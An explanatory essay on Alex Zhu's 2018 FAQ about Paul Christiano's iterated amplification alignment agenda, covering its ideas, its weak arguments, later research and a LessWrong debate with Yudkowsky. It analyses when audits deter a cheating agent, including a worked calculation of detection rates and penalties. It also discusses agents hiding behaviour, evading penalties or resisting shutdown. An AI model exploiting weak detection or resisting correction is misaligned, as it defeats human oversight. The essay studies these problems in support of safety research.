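# Alex Zhu's "Paul's research agenda FAQ" (2018) and explaining another researcher's work

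## Christiano's agenda, research debt and how the FAQ was written

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) is a set of twenty-nine questions and answers about Paul Christiano's plan for making very capable AI systems safe. Zhu, who posts as zhukeepa, published it on the discussion forum LessWrong on 1 July 2018. Christiano had been writing about the plan for several years by then, but people who had read much of his writing, including Zhu, still misunderstood it. Zhu responded with research distillation, which means turning difficult research into an explanation that others can follow. The FAQ is also a third-party explanation, since the ideas are Christiano's.

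### The problem Christiano was working on

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI to work on AI alignment. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), he defined alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". The definition doesn't require the AI to succeed, so an assistant that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable is incompetent but aligned. It would be misaligned if it booked the wrong train to keep its owner out of the way. Christiano worried about a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking. He compared misaligned systems in that world to having ten bad employees for every human, and guessed that the risk of failing at alignment makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

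Zhu says the agenda aims for AI assistants that are as powerful as anything a developer could build while ignoring safety, and that only try to help their operators, never attempting to kill or manipulate them. Achieving either goal alone is much easier. The first goal matters because if the safe assistant is clearly worse than the unsafe one, a company or country in a race has a strong reason to switch. Christiano told Filan that people may have no good way to opt out when nothing else gets the work done as efficiently. Zhu adds that the assistants would not by themselves prevent nuclear war or work out what humans ultimately value, but would help people trying to do those things, as a thousand competent colleagues would.

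Both parts face a technical obstacle. Developers train a learning system by scoring what it does, and somebody or something has to produce the scores. A person can score a restaurant recommendation, but nobody can look at a superhuman design for a power station and tell what score it deserves or whether it hides something harmful.

### One round of iterated amplification

Christiano's answer is iterated amplification, a scheme for making the scorer stronger along with the system. Issawiki's *My understanding of how IDA works*, one reader's notes, describes the first rounds. A person called Hugh starts by rating simple actions directly, and his ratings are used to train a first assistant, A₀. Like current software, A₀ is better than Hugh at some things and worse at others.

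Suppose Hugh wants to know which of three houses to buy, and the question is too big for A₀. He splits it up, asking one copy of A₀ to compare the surveyors' reports, another to add up the likely repair costs, and another to check the morning commute. He reads the answers, sends a few follow-up questions to fresh copies, and decides. Combining Hugh with copies of A₀ in this way is the amplification step, and it produces a system that is slower than A₀ but more capable. Researchers write this system as Amplifyᴴ(A₀), where H is the human.

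An hour of Hugh's time and thirty copies of A₀ is a lot to spend on every question. In the distillation step the developers therefore train a single fast agent, A₁, to approach what the combined system can do. Zhu lists the ingredients: A₁ learns partly by imitating the combined system, partly by reinforcement learning with rewards that the combined system helps to set, and partly through tests in which people go looking for situations that would tempt it into subversion. The result is stronger than A₀ and much weaker than the team that trained it, which Zhu describes as two steps forward and one step back. Copies of A₁ then take the place of A₀, Hugh moves on to harder questions, and the cycle repeats:

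Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplifyᴴ(Aₙ))

(The word "distillation" has nothing to do here with research distillation. It is a term from machine learning for squeezing a big slow system into a small fast one.)

The overseer in this scheme is thus usually Hugh with a team of assistants he has reason to trust, and the hope is that the team is always more capable than the one agent it is training. When Zhu wrote, this had been proposed but not demonstrated. Nearly four months later, OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) still described the idea as in its very early stages, with completed experiments only on simple toy algorithmic problems.

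### Act-based agents, corrigibility and HCH

Three further ideas carry most of the weight in the FAQ.

An act-based agent chooses each action by what its overseer would approve of in the short term, and has no long-term goal of its own. Zhu describes it as optimising each action for something like the score from 1 to 5 that people would give if they simply saw it act. If an agent with the goal of maximising profits over ten years could delete an email that would lead its owner to switch it off, it would have a reason to do so, because it earns nothing while switched off. An act-based agent would consider only how its overseer would rate the deletion.

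Corrigibility, in Christiano's broad sense, is a disposition to stay correctable, keep the overseer informed and in control, and be cautious about whether one is helping. Zhu describes it as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible assistant asks when it is unsure what its overseer would approve of. This caution matters especially in iterated amplification, because each round relies on the judgment of assistants from the previous one, and a small misunderstanding could otherwise grow over successive rounds.

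HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested the recursive acronym. In this thought experiment, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. If each Hugh passes on ten sub-questions, there are a million Hughs at the sixth level down. Nobody could build this, but Christiano introduced it to specify what a person would conclude with as much time and help as they liked. Zhu uses it as a rough standard for the assistants, which should think in ways that an HCH would approve of.

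The tree comes in two versions. In weak HCH, members can only pass questions down the branches and answers back up. In strong HCH, they can also talk to each other directly and read and write a shared memory, which lets the tree carry out any computation. The difference matters when a task needs a lot of accumulated knowledge. A weak HCH of somebody who has never learned calculus would struggle to design a rocket, since each copy starts from the same ignorance and can only pass up an answer. The members of a strong HCH could gradually build up the mathematics in the shared memory.

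Zhu corrects the picture most readers have in two ways. The figure in each box should be a corrigible assistant rather than a human. Also, no agent produced by distillation reasons like an HCH internally. The resemblance is closest during amplification, when copies of the agent actually divide up a task.

### Why the agenda was hard to learn

In mid-2018, all of this was scattered across Christiano's blog, where he had worked it out one problem at a time, with much of the argument in the comments. The pointers at the end of Zhu's answers show roughly how much reading was involved. They lead to about twenty posts by Christiano, with titles such as "The informed oversight problem", "Reliability amplification" and "Benign model-free RL", as well as to posts by others and to individual comments.

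The vocabulary had also changed. The scheme had been called ALBA and then "iterated distillation and amplification". Christiano defined HCH in its weak form in January 2016, but by the time of the FAQ he used the term for the strong form. According to Zhu, most readers still took it to mean the weak one. Neither side notices this kind of confusion, so a reader could follow every step of a new post, find that the tree of Hughs couldn't do what Christiano expected of it, and conclude that he had made an elementary mistake. Zhu records a similar misreading of the training scheme. People thought it consisted only of repeatedly amplifying an assistant and imitating the result, which leaves out the parts meant to keep the agent safe.

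Others had already tried to explain the agenda, and Zhu recommends Ajeya Cotra's summary as an introduction. For discussion, Zhu lists Yudkowsky, Jessica Taylor and Wei Dai, among others. Yudkowsky's contribution gives the best sense of how the agenda looked to a well-informed critic. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), a barely edited summary with Christiano's replies inserted, Yudkowsky complains of "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might have in mind. Christiano's answers to his objections seemed to make other difficulties worse, and Yudkowsky could not find one setting of all the variables at which the whole scheme worked.

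Perhaps no consistent setting exists, in which case the agenda fails, or perhaps Christiano had one in his head and nobody had written it down in one piece. These two cases look the same from outside, and a good explanation is one of the few things that could distinguish them.

Christiano's own writing became more orderly after the FAQ. By November 2018 the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for alignment research, was republishing his posts as a curated sequence called "Iterated Amplification". Even so, Chi Nguyen wrote in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) that the sequence "can be quite difficult to understand".

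### Research debt

A year before Zhu's post, Chris Olah and Shan Carter named this condition in *Research Debt* (2017), an essay that Olah mainly wrote and Carter illustrated. Research debt is the work a field has left undone in explaining and digesting its ideas. They compare it to technical debt in programming, where a quick fix today makes later changes slower.

Their central argument is that an author writes an explanation once, but every reader has to put effort into understanding it. Suppose that each person in a field of N people puts effort a into writing up their ideas and effort b into understanding each colleague. Each person's effort is then roughly a + bN, for a total of about aN + bN² across the field. If the number of people doubles, the total effort of writing doubles, while the total effort of understanding quadruples. Past some size nobody can keep up, and people retreat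 into specialities. The remedy is to put more effort into writing so that each explanation takes less effort to understand. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about thirty hours in all.

Christiano's audience was far smaller, but explaining his work could still save more time than it took. If Zhu had spent a hundred hours on the FAQ and it saved each reader two, it would have broken even at fifty readers. Those figures are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula also leaves out the time a third party spends learning the ideas without such an explanation, and the time the originator spends on the explainer's questions and on corrections.

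Olah and Carter make two other claims that bear on Zhu's case. The first is that explaining an idea well often means transforming it, by finding a better abstraction or notation, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they think researchers can't hand the work to less skilled non-experts. The second is that researchers get too little credit for explanation to make it worth taking time from new results. People who would like to specialise in it find no career path, few places to learn, and colleagues who don't count it as a real contribution. Olah and Carter think these problems are more common than a wish among researchers to make their work look difficult. They argue from their own experience rather than data, and their essay also promotes Distill, the journal in which it appeared. Still, their description fits Christiano's agenda closely, especially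 their remark that some individuals hold a much more developed version of an idea than the public one.

At about the same time as the FAQ, Zhu published a separate post on agent foundations, the more mathematical line of alignment research that Yudkowsky's institute favoured, so Zhu was not the unskilled outsider they warn against. But Christiano worked on a different line of research, which Zhu had found confusing at first.

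### How Zhu wrote the FAQ

Zhu describes being very confused about the agenda for a long time, talking with other people who had similar confusions, and then clarifying with Christiano "many times over". The FAQ's questions are mostly objections, phrased as an exasperated reader might phrase them ("This corrigibility thing still seems really fishy"), and presumably mark where Zhu and the others had got stuck.

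Even after Zhu's many conversations with Christiano, earlier drafts of the FAQ contained serious errors, which Christiano asked Zhu to correct. Zhu doesn't say what they were. The errors are perhaps the most telling fact about how the FAQ was written, because few people can have had more opportunity to get the agenda right than someone who had questioned its originator repeatedly. Without Christiano's check, they would have been published in an FAQ meant to clear up confusion. Ryan Carey, David Krueger, Rohin Shah, Eric Rogstad and Eli Tyre also gave suggestions and feedback.

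After publication, Zhu added a note about the corrections to the second paragraph of the FAQ. According to the note, Christiano has no major disagreement with anything in the text, might have put many small points differently, and endorses it as "a reasonable representation of his views". The note begins with "ETA" ("edited to add") and seems to respond to Yudkowsky, who had asked in the comments how far Christiano endorsed the FAQ; a reply to him points out that the post "now contains" the passage. The first readers therefore could not have known about the corrections, although these came before publication.

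The note is Zhu's report of what Christiano thought rather than Christiano's own statement, though Christiano was active in the comments below it and could easily have objected. Christiano vouched for the FAQ as an account of his views, but that is not evidence that the views are right, and it doesn't make every analogy in the text his own. Zhu had said from the start that the contents were "my own views of Paul's views" unless otherwise stated.

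Zhu also limited the FAQ to clearing up common misunderstandings of the agenda, rather than introducing it or giving an airtight defence of it. Newcomers were supposed to read Cotra first. Zhu admits to still being confused about two things, how a strong HCH would use its shared memory and what it means for an HCH to approve of an agent's thinking. The second is the standard Zhu gives for how the assistants should reason.

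## What the FAQ argues, and where its arguments are weak

Most of the questions in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* challenge the answer just before them. Zhu wrote both the questions and the answers, so the FAQ includes only objections Zhu anticipated, but they are good objections and several are convincing. They mostly concern how to keep a capable agent honest, and then whether an agent built this way could think well enough to be useful.

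### From approval to explanations

The objector opens with the standard worry that nobody knows how to give an AI human values, and that an AI with slightly wrong values has reasons to manipulate people and resist being switched off. Zhu replies that the agent has to learn only what its overseer would approve of in the short term, and that the most important part of this is easy to learn. Zhu quotes Christiano's remark that "only the vaguest understanding of humans" is enough to guess that the user would not approve of being killed. An agent with a crude understanding of its user's wishes still knows to ask questions and not to manipulate, and it can then improve its understanding.

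An agent that knows what people dislike can still do it out of sight. Suppose an assistant has to cut a factory's costs and does it by cancelling the safety inspections. An overseer who sees only the lower bill will give it 5 out of 5. The objector likewise says that this training rewards an agent for appearing to do what its operator wants. Christiano himself later became somewhat less enthusiastic about the idea. In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, he called his post on approval-directed agents his favourite, but added that he clearly hadn't understood where the difficulties were.

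Zhu's remedy is to train the agent to explain its actions as well as take them. The overseer picks some actions at random and questions the agent about them in as much detail as it likes, as a tax auditor questions a company about its expenses. If any justification looks subversive, the overseer punishes the agent severely. In the factory example, the overseer would ask where each saving came from.

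Zhu admits nothing guarantees that the agent's explanations will match its actual reasoning, but thinks honesty is probably the easiest way to earn reward, because lies have to be consistent with each other. For example, a company that lies about its spending has to make the numbers add up. Producing explanations that people can follow was also an unsolved problem, and the one Christiano was working on most at the time.

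The objector then asks whether the agent might learn to give justifications that only look innocent. Zhu answers that "by assumption" the overseer checks thoroughly enough to catch any subversive thinking. But the objection was that the overseer might be fooled, so this answer only restates what the scheme needs. Later, when the overseer has become a team, Zhu gives a reason to believe the assumption.

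Zhu acknowledges that even with thorough checking, an assistant might lead its operator to an extreme conclusion using only steps that the operator approves of. Zhu's example is an assistant that accidentally persuades its user to become a suicide bomber. Zhu calls this problem potentially severe but not a dealbreaker, because a clever human adviser could do the same and rational people are harder to lead astray. Zhu bases the last point on finding it hard to imagine being persuaded this way, but most people would say the same of themselves.

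### Keeping a team aligned

The argument so far concerns one agent, but in the amplification step many copies work together, and a group can go wrong even when none of its members means any harm. In Zhu's example, the operator wants more revenue from YouTube. Some agents suggest raising the number of views, and others, who don't know what the views are for, do this efficiently by counting every view three times. A group may also encounter an input, such as a weirdly compelling argument, that makes it "go insane".

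Christiano had a line of work for each problem. Reliability amplification means combining agents that are right some of the time, say 80%, into a group that is right almost always. Majority voting illustrates the idea, though the example is not Zhu's. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority of three will be right 90% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 99%. That works only if their mistakes are independent, and copies of one agent will tend to misread the same question in the same way. Security amplification means shrinking the set of inputs that make the group behave badly. Zhu says that nobody knew how to make agents more capable in this way without introducing misaligned behaviour.

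The objector also criticizes the distillation step, pointing out that an imitation loses details, which might be tolerable once but not after 100 rounds. If each round kept 99% of what mattered (a made-up figure), 100 rounds would keep about 37%. Zhu agrees, but replies that the training scheme involves more than imitation.

Zhu compares the scheme that people had in mind to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations finds better ones, the network learns to imitate the search's results, and the cycle repeats. According to Zhu, this accurately describes how the assistants gain capability, but imitation only gives each new agent a starting point. Most of the assurance that the agent is aligned is supposed to come from reinforcement learning, during which the previous assistants question the new agent about its thinking. Each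 generation therefore gets its own training in honesty and doesn't just inherit a degraded copy of its predecessor's.

The correction answers the objection about lost details, but it leaves Zhu's version depending almost entirely on the audits. A reader who has the AlphaGo Zero picture in mind would look for the weakness in the copying instead.

### Whether audits would deter cheating

The objector asks whether the new agent, which may be cleverer than any person, could manipulate its overseers. Zhu answers that the amplified team is much stronger than the agent, so it could recognise any subversive plan. A full examination takes a lot of resources, so the team does one only occasionally, at random, and punishes subversion extremely harshly. Zhu compares the agent to a taxpayer who is 99% sure of getting away with evasion but lives under a government that tortures and murders the families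 of those it catches.

Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose an agent gains G = 10 by cheating successfully and loses P = 2,000 if the overseer catches it. The overseer audits a fraction p = 1% of its actions, and an audit of a cheat exposes it with probability d, the detection rate. The overseer then catches a cheat with probability pd, and cheating is a bad bet when

pdP > (1 − pd)G

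If audits catch every cheat (d = 1), the left side is 20 and the right side is 9.9, so the agent does better by staying honest. If they catch only 40% of cheats (d = 0.4), the left side drops to 8 and the right side is 9.96, so the agent does better by cheating. The two sides are equal at a detection rate just under one half. The effect of the detection rate is hard to see in Zhu's taxpayer example because the 1% chance of disaster combines the chance of an audit with the chance that the auditor finds anything.

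The overseer could raise the penalty. At P = 5,000, even the weaker audits would be enough, because the left side would again be 20. But no penalty helps against a cheat that audits never detect, and the agent can choose how to cheat. Auditors who catch nineteen out of twenty kinds of fraud have a high average detection rate, but they will mostly face the twentieth kind. The scheme therefore needs a high detection rate for the best-hidden cheat available to the agent, which Zhu partly assumes.

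A stronger overseer helps, but it can still miss a particular hidden flaw, just as good programmers sometimes miss bugs written by worse ones. Detection is still uncertain in practice. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

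Another weakness of the comparison with a taxpayer is that a taxpayer can be deterred by reading about the penalty, while training changes a model only through the rewards and penalties it actually receives. In the example with d = 0.4, training would punish one cheat in 250 and reward the other 249. Even if the penalties are large enough to outweigh all those rewards, the model might learn to avoid cheating in general or only the kinds that audits expose.

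Christiano himself now stresses this possibility. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that models trained against penalties may "simply try harder to avoid being penalized for bad behavior", and that recent evidence has made this look more likely. A sufficiently capable model of this kind would have a reason to stop people from detecting the problem. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he adds that recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical. This evidence counts against the hope that harsh enough punishment will make an agent too scared to misbehave, but it doesn't test the FAQ's scheme, since the companies involved weren't training their models under an amplified overseer that was always ahead of them.

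### Corrigibility as the thing to preserve

If an overseer delegates checking to an assistant, which delegates to another, and so on for a hundred layers, the overseer should expect the last assistant to have a very distorted idea of the instructions. Zhu accepts this and says it is why the agenda tries to preserve corrigibility, which includes asking when unsure, rather than alignment alone.

The objector replies that corrigibility could get distorted too. Zhu then reports Christiano's intuitions that corrigibility has a simple core that people could easily impart to a powerful AI, and that it is robust because a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more so. In support, Zhu suggests that someone extremely cautious about how things go wrong will want to learn more ways they can go wrong, and will become more cautious as a result. Zhu also compares corrigible assistants to people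 who care about the truth and know that they have blind spots, and so tend to have truer beliefs over time.

Both comparisons start with someone who already wants the right thing. An agent that cared about seeming helpful would also study its failures, and would become very good at seeming helpful. So the argument for robustness works only if the agent first crosses some threshold, as Zhu acknowledges, and only good oversight can show whether it has. Zhu also says that a corrigible supervisor can't vouch for a new agent if the supervisor's own evaluations are unreliable. Corrigibility was supposed to reduce the reliance on audits, but it depends on the audits working. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that training could easily find this simple core at all.

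Zhu doesn't overstate these arguments, and notes that Christiano agreed corrigibility might not be safely learnable, or might not be robust. In either case, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

### Two billion years of reflection

Even if the oversight works, the assistants still have to be clever enough, and the process begins with a restricted question-answering system that Zhu compares to a much better Wolfram|Alpha. Zhu argues that a reasoner past a certain threshold can work out anything if it reflects for long enough, because every hard insight is a chain of easier ones.

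The illustration is Fermat's last theorem, starting from arithmetic. Zhu suggests that a person with an IQ of 180 could prove it in 2,000 years, since people with lower IQs than that made most of the progress in mathematics. Somebody with an IQ of 160 could make one year of that person's progress in 100 years, and would need 200,000 years. The same exchange rate between 160 and 140 gives 20 million years, and between 140 and 120 it gives

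2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The argument assumes a finite exchange rate at every step, so that no insight is permanently out of reach for the slower thinker. The exact rate hardly matters. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the answer would be two trillion years, and the person would still prove the theorem. The calculation does show how badly intuition copes with two billion years, but it won't do much to persuade someone who doubts that an ordinary person could ever prove the theorem, because the assumption is what they doubt.

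The ladder also has to stop somewhere. If it could always go down another rung, it would imply that a chimpanzee could prove Fermat's last theorem, and Christiano thinks chimpanzees are below the threshold. He thinks most people past some level of intelligence are above it. That is a separate claim about where the threshold lies, and the agenda also needs the first assistant to be above it.

The 2,000-year step at the top of the ladder is doubtful too. Generations of mathematicians taught and corrected each other, but one person working alone might spend centuries building on a mistake. A team of copies could check each other's work, but again this helps only if they don't share the blind spot that caused the mistake.

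Zhu admits to two confusions, both in this half of the FAQ. Zhu is unsure what it means for an HCH (the idealised tree of reasoners) to approve of an agent's thinking, so the FAQ doesn't answer the objector's question about what such approval implies about the assistants' capabilities. Zhu is also unsure how a strong HCH would use its shared memory, and only compares its members to ants in a colony, carrying out the work of a larger mind. This picture helps with capability but makes alignment harder, because well-meaning members who don't know what the whole tree is doing could carry out a plan that none of them would endorse.

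### The four open problems

Zhu closes by asking how close the agenda is to completion and answers "Not very close." People often took Christiano's optimism as a claim to have solved alignment, when he only expected to solve these problems well enough for the agenda to work:

- Worst-case guarantees: how to be sure that the assistants, and the oversight of them, won't fail badly even once.
- Transparent cognition: how to get useful information out of a trained network about what it represents and knows.
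- Formalising corrigibility: how to define it precisely enough to prove that systems above some low threshold become corrigible and stay so.
- Aligned capability amplification: how to combine agents into something stronger without introducing misalignment.

All four were still open at the end of 2026, although researchers had made progress on parts of them.

Testing alone can't give a worst-case guarantee. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of showing it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has worked on estimating the probability of such rare events from a network's internals. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, an ARC collaborator reports that methods of this kind beat naive sampling. ARC then moved to theory on simpler, randomly initialised networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's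 Research* presents an algorithm that reads the weights of a simple network and estimates its average output more efficiently than running it on many random inputs. This is progress, but the algorithm's accuracy holds on average over random networks, which is far from a guarantee about the worst behaviour of a trained one.

Transparent cognition has progressed the most, though the leading teams have lowered their aims. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand networks' mechanisms towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models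 do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems.

A method from the same company shows why this matters for the FAQ's audits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. An auditor who relied on the model's own account would have missed these cases. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked the cases by independent methods. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is more hopeful about fully understanding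 models and argues, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons are already legible.

Formalising corrigibility has fared worst. Christiano's 2026 summary of alignment research omits it, and sorts most current work into shaping how models generalise, preventing malicious behaviour and detecting misalignment. The original intuition was that a broad range of systems would settle into corrigibility. Nobody has proved this, and Christiano's worry about models that learn to evade penalties makes it seem less plausible than it did in 2018.

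Zhu's main hope for aligned amplification was Ought, a research non-profit that was gathering data on how people break tasks into pieces. Christiano was on its board in 2021, according to Filan. The data mattered because some tasks are harder to break up than others. The FAQ's examples are Go, which an HCH could play by searching through possible moves, and translation, which depends on a feel for the language that nobody can fully spell out. Christiano had suggested that at some point one just has to rely on a statistical regularity. In Ought's experiments, people who each saw only a small part of a problem tried to solve it together. The experiments didn't settle whether all important tasks can be divided this way. Ought then turned to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models, which became a separate company in 2023.

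### Christiano's later research

By the 2021 session, Christiano had moved on too. He described his theoretical work as a path from approval-directed agents to iterated amplification, then to "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and a new project. He gave about even odds that somebody could find an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looks on paper as if it should just work, and said most of his colleagues were more doubtful.

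He left OpenAI that year and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. In September 2026 he joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4%. By November he was saying that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was more like 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

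In 2026 Christiano is doing research at ARC, where he is executive director again. The plan is to find mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train it on a better objective. This is aimed at the problem the FAQ's audits ran into, but the explanation would come from analysing the network, so nobody would have to trust the agent's account of itself. The plan works only if good explanations exist, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and if finding them is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

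## What Yudkowsky, Christiano and others argued in the comments

Yudkowsky began by asking how far Christiano endorsed the FAQ, which seems not to have had its endorsement note yet. He didn't want to argue at length with a text Christiano might disown, so he offered a guess at where the two of them disagreed. He wrote about both of them in the third person and supplied some of Christiano's likely replies. Christiano answered in several long comments, accepting parts of the guess and correcting others. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team called the dialogue really helpful in *10 posts I like in the 2018 review*. It is also the best available check on the FAQ, because Christiano explains in his own words several things Zhu had explained for him.

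### Whether training produces what it aims for

Developers would train the agents in Christiano's scheme by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. Yudkowsky expected this to produce an agent that mostly does what the training rewarded, but with "weird squiggles". He had in mind adversarial examples, such as photographs that a network mislabels after someone alters a few pixels, though they still look ordinary to a person. He argued that a powerful agent searches so hard for good plans that it will run into the strange cases where its training fails, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them all. He also cited natural selection, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures who want many other things.

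He also thought the first agent would already be dangerous, because it would have to be very clever to build further aligned agents. A person with an IQ of 100, he wrote, couldn't build an aligned human with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. This is compatible with the FAQ's claim about two billion years of reflection. If Zhu's exchange rate of 100 years to 1 holds for every 20 points of IQ, a thousand years at IQ 100 are worth about five weeks at IQ 140. The practical question is how much thinking time the amplification step can provide with reasonable resources.

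Yudkowsky understood the plan to require complicated recursive training to work on the first try, with only about six months of extra work. He compared this to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images and another tries to spot them. GANs are notoriously unstable, and he said that in a world where Christiano's plan worked, they would have worked straight away. Christiano replied that they did. Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs, has said he had them running the night he thought of them. Christiano added that GANs are unstable in about the ways one would expect on paper, and that it would be fine if alignment turned out to be as much trouble as GANs.

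He also rejected the idea that his methods had to work the first time, saying that developers could run many experiments on smaller systems whose failures would not be catastrophic. He wanted keeping alignment methods up to date to take little work compared with improving the AI, and both to go on in parallel. He compared this to writing a cryptography library that works at any level of security. The programmers have to work hard to get it running and to scale it up the first few times. After that, when eavesdroppers get faster computers, users just choose a higher security setting.

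Christiano put the chance that alignment is this kind of task at over 1/3, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it isn't. So Christiano may also have thought that alignment probably doesn't scale so neatly. He said he gave significant probability to a future of constant ad hoc work, and wanted institutions that could support it. The comparison to the library is also generous, because nobody had defined a corrigible agent as exactly as cryptographers can define a failure.

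Christiano answered that developers can deal with the squiggles by training an agent on the strange inputs it generates as well as on ordinary ones. Mistakes then become rare, and developers can correct those that remain. But this doesn't help if the agent's one mistake is to dismantle the mechanism for correcting it. He therefore hoped for a model that never fails irrecoverably, even in the lab, though it could be imperfect in other respects. Such a model could keep a wide safety margin. For example, an agent running a power grid could refuse every action that might lock out its operators, including some that would have been harmless.

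This hope requires that keeping the margin not make the job much harder to learn, and that developers be able to distinguish a model that always keeps it from one that would cross it in some odd situation. Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker against a model that only has to stay inside a wide margin, since most squiggles wouldn't matter. It still applies to the second requirement, because developers may not think of the odd situation. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky wasn't engaging with this hope, and couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky didn't understand it or was trying to convey some subtle intuition.

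Another commenter doubted that avoiding catastrophe is a separable job at all. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, many small decisions that err in the same direction could add up to a disaster. The commenter wrote the training target roughly as

V(π) = average of f(o, a) − worst case of c(o, π(o))

Here π is the agent's policy, o is what it observes, a is the action it takes, f scores ordinary performance, and c measures how catastrophic a response is. The average scores each decision separately, but decisions interact. One wrong character in a program matters a lot if the rest is correct, but hardly at all if the program was already broken. Christiano replied that his schemes leave such interactions to the overseer, who can allow for them when scoring. He added that the interactions count against his approach only if some unaligned AI would handle them better. He granted that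 the result wouldn't be the best policy by the overseer's values, but he was trying to rule out one class of failures.

### Whether deference is unnatural

Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. But he thought training on human-labelled examples would be very unlikely to find it, because deference is "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition". He asked readers to imagine a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17) and is otherwise sane. Such a mind is possible, and a fairly short description might specify it, but it would have to avoid ever correcting the mistake or learning to work around it. Training a network on human guesses about how such a mind would behave would almost certainly produce something else, because everything the network learned about arithmetic would count against the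 belief.

The pressure against deference comes from the agent's own preferences. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, a later essay, explains that researchers thought corrigibility was unnatural because a rational agent should want to keep its preferences. An agent that wants to cure malaria will expect fewer cures if somebody gives it a different aim. Yudkowsky's own example was people brought up to respect and obey an alien that eats babies. He thought they would stop deferring to it as they grew more intelligent and followed their own thinking further.

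A commenter pointed out that this combines two claims, that adults with settled values would refuse to start deferring to the alien and that people raised from childhood to defer would stop. The first doesn't imply the second, and an agent in training is more like the child. The commenter also argued that better reasoning destroys values that rest on a factual error, but needn't destroy others, such as a wish to let people run their own lives. That weakens the comparison with 51, because no fact refutes such a wish the way arithmetic refutes the belief about 51. A milder form of Yudkowsky's worry still applies, since deferring can conflict with other things the agent wants.

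Christiano thought Yudkowsky was mostly asking whether a model trained to be corrigible in one situation would stay corrigible in a new one. "I don't care about question 3," he wrote of this, and said he hadn't seriously discussed relying on such generalisation for more than four years. His own questions were whether agents can combine into a stronger agent without introducing new incorrigible behaviour, and how much bigger a model must be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. When a reader later challenged the phrase "don't care", Christiano said it was much too strong. He did care how corrigibility generalises, but his agenda didn't rely on it generalising because he was trying to solve alignment under more pessimistic assumptions.

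In a parallel discussion of agent foundations, he also responded to the comparison with natural selection. He argued that evolution did nothing to prevent this kind of failure, whereas developers can train an agent in situations where the intended aim and other aims lead to different actions. They can also use an overseer nearly as intelligent as the agent, even if amplification fails. He thought training for corrigibility was closer to breeding animals for docility than to breeding them to care about some precise goal, and that there was a reasonable chance humans could breed docile superhumans with methods already known.

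Yudkowsky distrusted the recursion itself. He wrote that nobody gets an aeroplane by working out how to build birds and then joining them into larger and larger platforms, and that anyone who understands aerodynamics can build the aeroplane directly. Christiano accepted much of this. He said that any safe way of amplifying agents could probably also produce a safe AI directly, using an enormous amount of computation, and he called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. But he noted that AlphaGo Zero's designers also needed a procedure that would play perfect Go given unlimited computation, and still needed repeated rounds of training to get a good player with a feasible amount. The rounds save computation, but the knowledge of how to do the task safely has to come from somewhere else.

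Christiano guessed that amplification accounted for half of their disagreement. The other half was whether anything like gradient descent could give a worst-case guarantee.

### Inspecting thoughts step by step

Yudkowsky's remaining objection, which he considered less central, was to the idea that humans or their assistants could inspect and approve each step of an agent's thinking. He argued that anyone who could tell from single steps whether the whole would be intelligent, corrigible and aligned would already know how to build an aligned AI, so the inspection is as hard as the original problem. He also thought that verbal reasoning leaves out much of what makes people intelligent. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't improve by playing it lacks an essential ability, and an inspector would have to judge steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go".

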